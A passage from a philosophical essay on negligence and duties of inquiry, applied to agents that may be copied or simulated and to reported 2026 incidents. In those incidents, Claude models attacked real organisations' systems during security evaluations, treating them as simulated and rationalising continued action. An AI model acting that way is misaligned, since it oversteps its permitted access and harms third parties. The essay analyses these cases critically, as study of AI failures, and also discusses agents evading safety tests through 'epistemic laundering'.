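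However, the rule doesn't specify how much evidence a person has to look for, and looking takes resources. Suppose the shipowner thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the ship is unsound. An inspection means a loss of 10 points, a refit a loss of 100, and losing the ship and its passengers a loss of 10,000. Assume that an inspection always shows whether the ship is sound and that a refit makes it safe.

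| What the shipowner does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Sails without inspecting | 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 |
| Refits without inspecting | 100 |
| Inspects, and refits only if necessary | 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 15 |

Inquiry is a precaution, so the Hand formula applies to it, with the cost of inquiry as the burden. The shipowner owes his passengers an inspection. If the chance that the ship was unsound fell below about 0.1 per cent, the inspection would cost more than it was worth, and he could let the ship sail without one.

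The walker would gain little by investigating whether the copy exists. Outcomes range from 0 to 10 points, and the copy can change her result by at most 0.01 points on average, so even a certain answer could not gain her more than that. She is not obliged to spend an afternoon on research for so small a benefit, especially since she would probably still be uncertain at the end.

The answer changes if many choices depend on the same reasoning. The designer of a program that will face the walker's choice a million times may gain 0.01 points each time, or 10,000 in all, by settling the question once. A scientist who plans to run ancestor simulations also has much more to gain from thinking about Greene's argument than someone who will never run one.

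Estimating what more thinking is worth also takes thinking, and this could go on forever. In practice, the walker can stop once the most she could lose, multiplied by the highest probability she takes seriously, is less than what she would give up by thinking for another minute.

### What a person should have known

This method doesn't help with a scenario that has never occurred to the agent, because she has no probability to multiply. How much effort she should have made to find such scenarios depends on her position.

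The philosopher Sanford Goldberg's *Should Have Known* (2017) connects the phrase with what other people are entitled to expect. A doctor who has stopped reading medical journals may have no evidence of a recent discovery, but she should still have known about it, because her patients rely on her to keep up. The Privy Council similarly judged the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer by what a properly qualified and alert chief engineer would have realised.

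By this standard, few people are negligent for not knowing about duplication. Nobody relies on a walker to follow the literature on self-location. But a company that offered to copy people's minds would be negligent if it didn't know about duplication, and so would someone who designs agents that others can copy. A designer who has never considered what such an agent will do when it has a copy is not excused by the fact that most people haven't considered it either.

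In 1983, Holly Smith discussed a doctor who harms a baby with a treatment that a recent journal had warned against. Philosophers who write on culpable ignorance disagree about why the doctor is to blame. He does what he thinks is best when he treats the baby, so if he is to blame, it seems to be because he failed to read the journal earlier. But he may not have realised that he was doing anything wrong then, either. Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman develop this point and conclude that a person is to blame for acting in ignorance only if the ignorance can be traced to an earlier act or omission that he knew was wrong.

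On their view, every culpable failure to think about a scenario stems from something more like recklessness, so the woman who has never heard of copies, and never avoided hearing about them, is blameless. The Model Penal Code is stricter and does not require an earlier guilty choice. Their view also makes blame hard to assign, because we seldom know how anyone came to overlook something. That seems a reason to be careful about blaming people, but not to deny that some of them should have thought about the scenario.

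Criminal law usually treats a defendant who is negligent because he chose to get drunk as if he were reckless, a rule that *Intoxication, Recklessness, and Negligence* (2012) calls the Intoxication Recklessness Principle. He was not aware of the risk, but he cannot use that to reduce his guilt. A person who took a pill to stop herself from thinking about copies, knowing that she was about to make a decision that could harm one, would have no better excuse.

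A more general doubt is whether anyone can be at fault for a belief, since people cannot believe things at will. Simion's *On Exercising Epistemic Agency* sets out this doubt and the usual answer, that agency requires only a capacity to act for reasons. A duty to inquire is easier still to defend, because the shipowner can choose whether to send for an inspector even if he cannot choose what he believes about the ship.

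David Lewis proposed in *Elusive Knowledge* (1996) that a person knows something when her evidence rules out every alternative except those that we may properly ignore. She may not properly ignore an alternative if she gives it, or ought to give it, a high enough credence. Lewis allowed that a lower credence could be enough when a mistake would be disastrous. This is similar to Reid's view about fire in the harbour.

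Two of his other rules do not carry over to decisions. One is that nobody may properly ignore a possibility that is actually true. This may be right for knowledge, since nobody can know something false, but it would make a careful person negligent whenever she was unlucky. The other is that a possibility is no longer properly ignored once someone attends to it. Mentioning the copy to the walker might therefore take away her knowledge that she has no copy, but she may still leave the possibility out of her decision. She is in a better position to do so than before, because she has now checked that the copy would make no difference.

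### Whether a simpler model is a form of blindness

The Axionic series has a rule against self-inflicted ignorance. According to paper IV.3, *Epistemic Integrity Theorem (EIT)*, an agent that endorses its own values on reflection cannot endorse a change that seriously worsens its ability to predict, given what is at stake. Without this rule, an agent could pass any safety test by adopting a model in which the forbidden act looked safe, which the series calls epistemic laundering.

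A model *M* is acceptable if

Score(*M*) ≥ BestScore − *κ*.

The score measures how well the model's predictions match observations. BestScore is the highest score among the models the agent could use, including any it has deleted but could easily rebuild. The tolerance *κ* shrinks as the stakes rise, so the agent can use rough models for trivial decisions but not for serious ones. The scoring rule has to be strictly proper, meaning an agent gets its best expected score only by stating its actual probabilities.

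Suppose an egoist removes copies from her model so that "me" always refers to exactly one person. The theorem is meant to prevent this, but the formula may not rule it out. If a copy leaves no trace in anything she will ever observe, the models with and without it make exactly the same predictions. They therefore get the same score, and she may use either, whatever the stakes for the copy.

Suppose the copy could leave a trace, and the walker's best model gives a probability of 0.001 to meeting it today. Under a proper rule that penalises a forecast by the square of its error, replacing 0.001 with 0 raises her expected penalty by 0.001², or one in a million, which will usually be within the tolerance. Another proper rule uses the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened, and there the same change makes her expected penalty infinite. The theorem requires only that the rule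 be proper, so whether she may simplify depends on which of these two rules is used.

If the score counts only past observations, the simpler model can score higher than the better one. The simpler model gives a meeting a probability of 0, so it takes no penalty on days without one, while the better model takes a small penalty on each of those days. The simpler model stays ahead until a meeting happens and its prediction is badly wrong. Checking past predictions is therefore weak protection against ignoring rare events.

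The formula works better for Dr. Evil. If he refuses to surrender, his probability of being tortured is 0 in a model without Dup and 1/2 in a model with equal credences. Under the squared penalty, leaving out Dup raises his expected penalty by 0.25. With so much at stake, the tolerance should be smaller than that, so he is not permitted to leave Dup out.

So whether a model that omits duplication breaks the rule depends on its purpose as well as its score. The walker choosing an umbrella can use a small model that leaves out her copy, because the decision is minor and she can add the copy back if a message from the Philosophy Defense Force arrives. She would be blinding herself if she left the copy out in a way she couldn't reverse, or because she disliked the conclusion it led to.

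The next paper in the series, the *Responsibility Attribution Theorem (RAT)*, describes negligence as incoherent for an agent of this kind. An agent is responsible for a harm if its act raises the risk of that harm by at least *ε* compared with carrying on as before, and some feasible alternative would lower the risk by at least *δ*. The agent must not endorse such an act.

These conditions resemble the Hand formula but leave out two of its terms. The risk is only the probability of harm, with no separate measure of how bad the harm would be. And an alternative counts if it is feasible, even if it is very expensive. Suppose a precaution would lower a risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent at ruinous cost. Hand might excuse an owner who did without it, but the theorem would not if *ε* and *δ* were both half a per cent. (Assume that the act had raised the risk from nothing.)

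The threshold *ε* also makes this paper more lenient than McFadzean's reply to egoists. An agent may carry on with an act that adds less than *ε* to the risk of harm, but McFadzean does not let an egoist ignore a symmetry with any nonzero probability. He could say that the threshold concerns what an agent does, while his rule concerns what its values mean. Even so, it would be odd if an agent could knowingly run a one-in-a-billion risk of harming a copy but had to rebuild its values because of a one-in-a-billion chance that the copy existed.

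It is also doubtful that negligence is incoherent in any ordinary sense. A shipowner who cares more about his money than about his passengers can be consistent. He is at fault because he neglects people he owes care to.

### Models that believed they were in a simulation

In 2026, several AI systems ignored the ordinary possibility that their surroundings were real. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected.

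Anthropic first thought that the models had attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the exercise. In September, it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation as too confident because it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. The assessment identified two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a task.

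Anthropic's definition of "recklessness" is broader than the Model Penal Code's because it does not require awareness of the risk. Awareness is hard to establish in a language model, but some of Anthropic's experiments give a rough test, because they replayed part of an incident with altered evidence to see whether the model's behaviour changed. If a model stops once it has clear evidence of a risk, its main fault was failing to recognise the risk, whereas if it recognises the risk and carries on, better evidence would not have been enough to stop it.

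In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 clearly read the evidence as coming from real systems in only about 1 per cent of its steps, and it never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real. When Anthropic showed fresh instances of the model each piece of evidence separately, they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. Anthropic called the model's assessment during the incident "not only biased but also negligent".

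Researchers strengthened the evidence that the target was real just before the model committed to a harmful plan. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real reliably stopped it from carrying out the plan by its original route. This looks like recklessness in the Code's sense, because the model could describe the risk and went ahead anyway.

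In one replay, a researcher asked the model for the probability that the target was real, and it answered 5 per cent. When asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent, although it had received no new evidence. Suppose abandoning the exercise would have done 1 unit of harm. Under the Hand formula, at 5 per cent, the model should have stopped if attacking a real organisation would do more than 20 units of harm. At 1 per cent, it should have stopped if the attack would do more than 100. The lower figure could not justify continuing, because a failed exercise matters very little compared with an attack on a real organisation.

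The model's answers also changed during the incident, much like the beliefs of Clifford's shipowner, who was sincere by the end. Shortly after the model committed to the plan, it acknowledged a possible effect on the real world in up to 88 per cent of its answers to inserted questions. This later fell to about 15 per cent, and then almost to zero. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, and only weak hints of hidden doubt when it examined the model's internal states.

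An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that it was a complete replica. Separate instances judged that 66 per cent of the evidence pointed to the real internet, but the model had read only 31 per cent that way. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped. In replays from that point, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5 per cent of the time, but it always stopped when researchers inserted into its reasoning a statement that the company was real. Its main fault seems to have been negligence in weighing the evidence, and the low rate of stopping counts against a more generous verdict.

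Claude Opus 4.7 accepted that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic considers the attack reckless, but the Code requires a separate judgement about a person's state of mind for each element of an offence. The model knew that the target was real, so it was not merely negligent about that. It was mainly negligent about permission, because it hardly ever questioned whether it had any, and its rate of engagement with the target fell from about 69 to 23 per cent when researchers added a notice that access was forbidden.

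All these models had some reason to think they were in a simulation, since their instructions implied it. But as with Matolcsi's Oracle, a high credence in being simulated would not have settled what to do. The stakes were far higher if the situation was real, and checking took little effort compared with the possible harm. Agents that are confident they are being tested may be the ones that ought to worry most about the unlikely scenario that they are not.

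Anthropic had itself overlooked a scenario in its testing, a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within its permitted limits. Whether that was negligent depends on what a developer in its position should have foreseen and on the resources such a test would have required. The company has since added one. In simulated versions of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right this time, but on Clifford's view that does not show they had good enough evidence to act on their belief.
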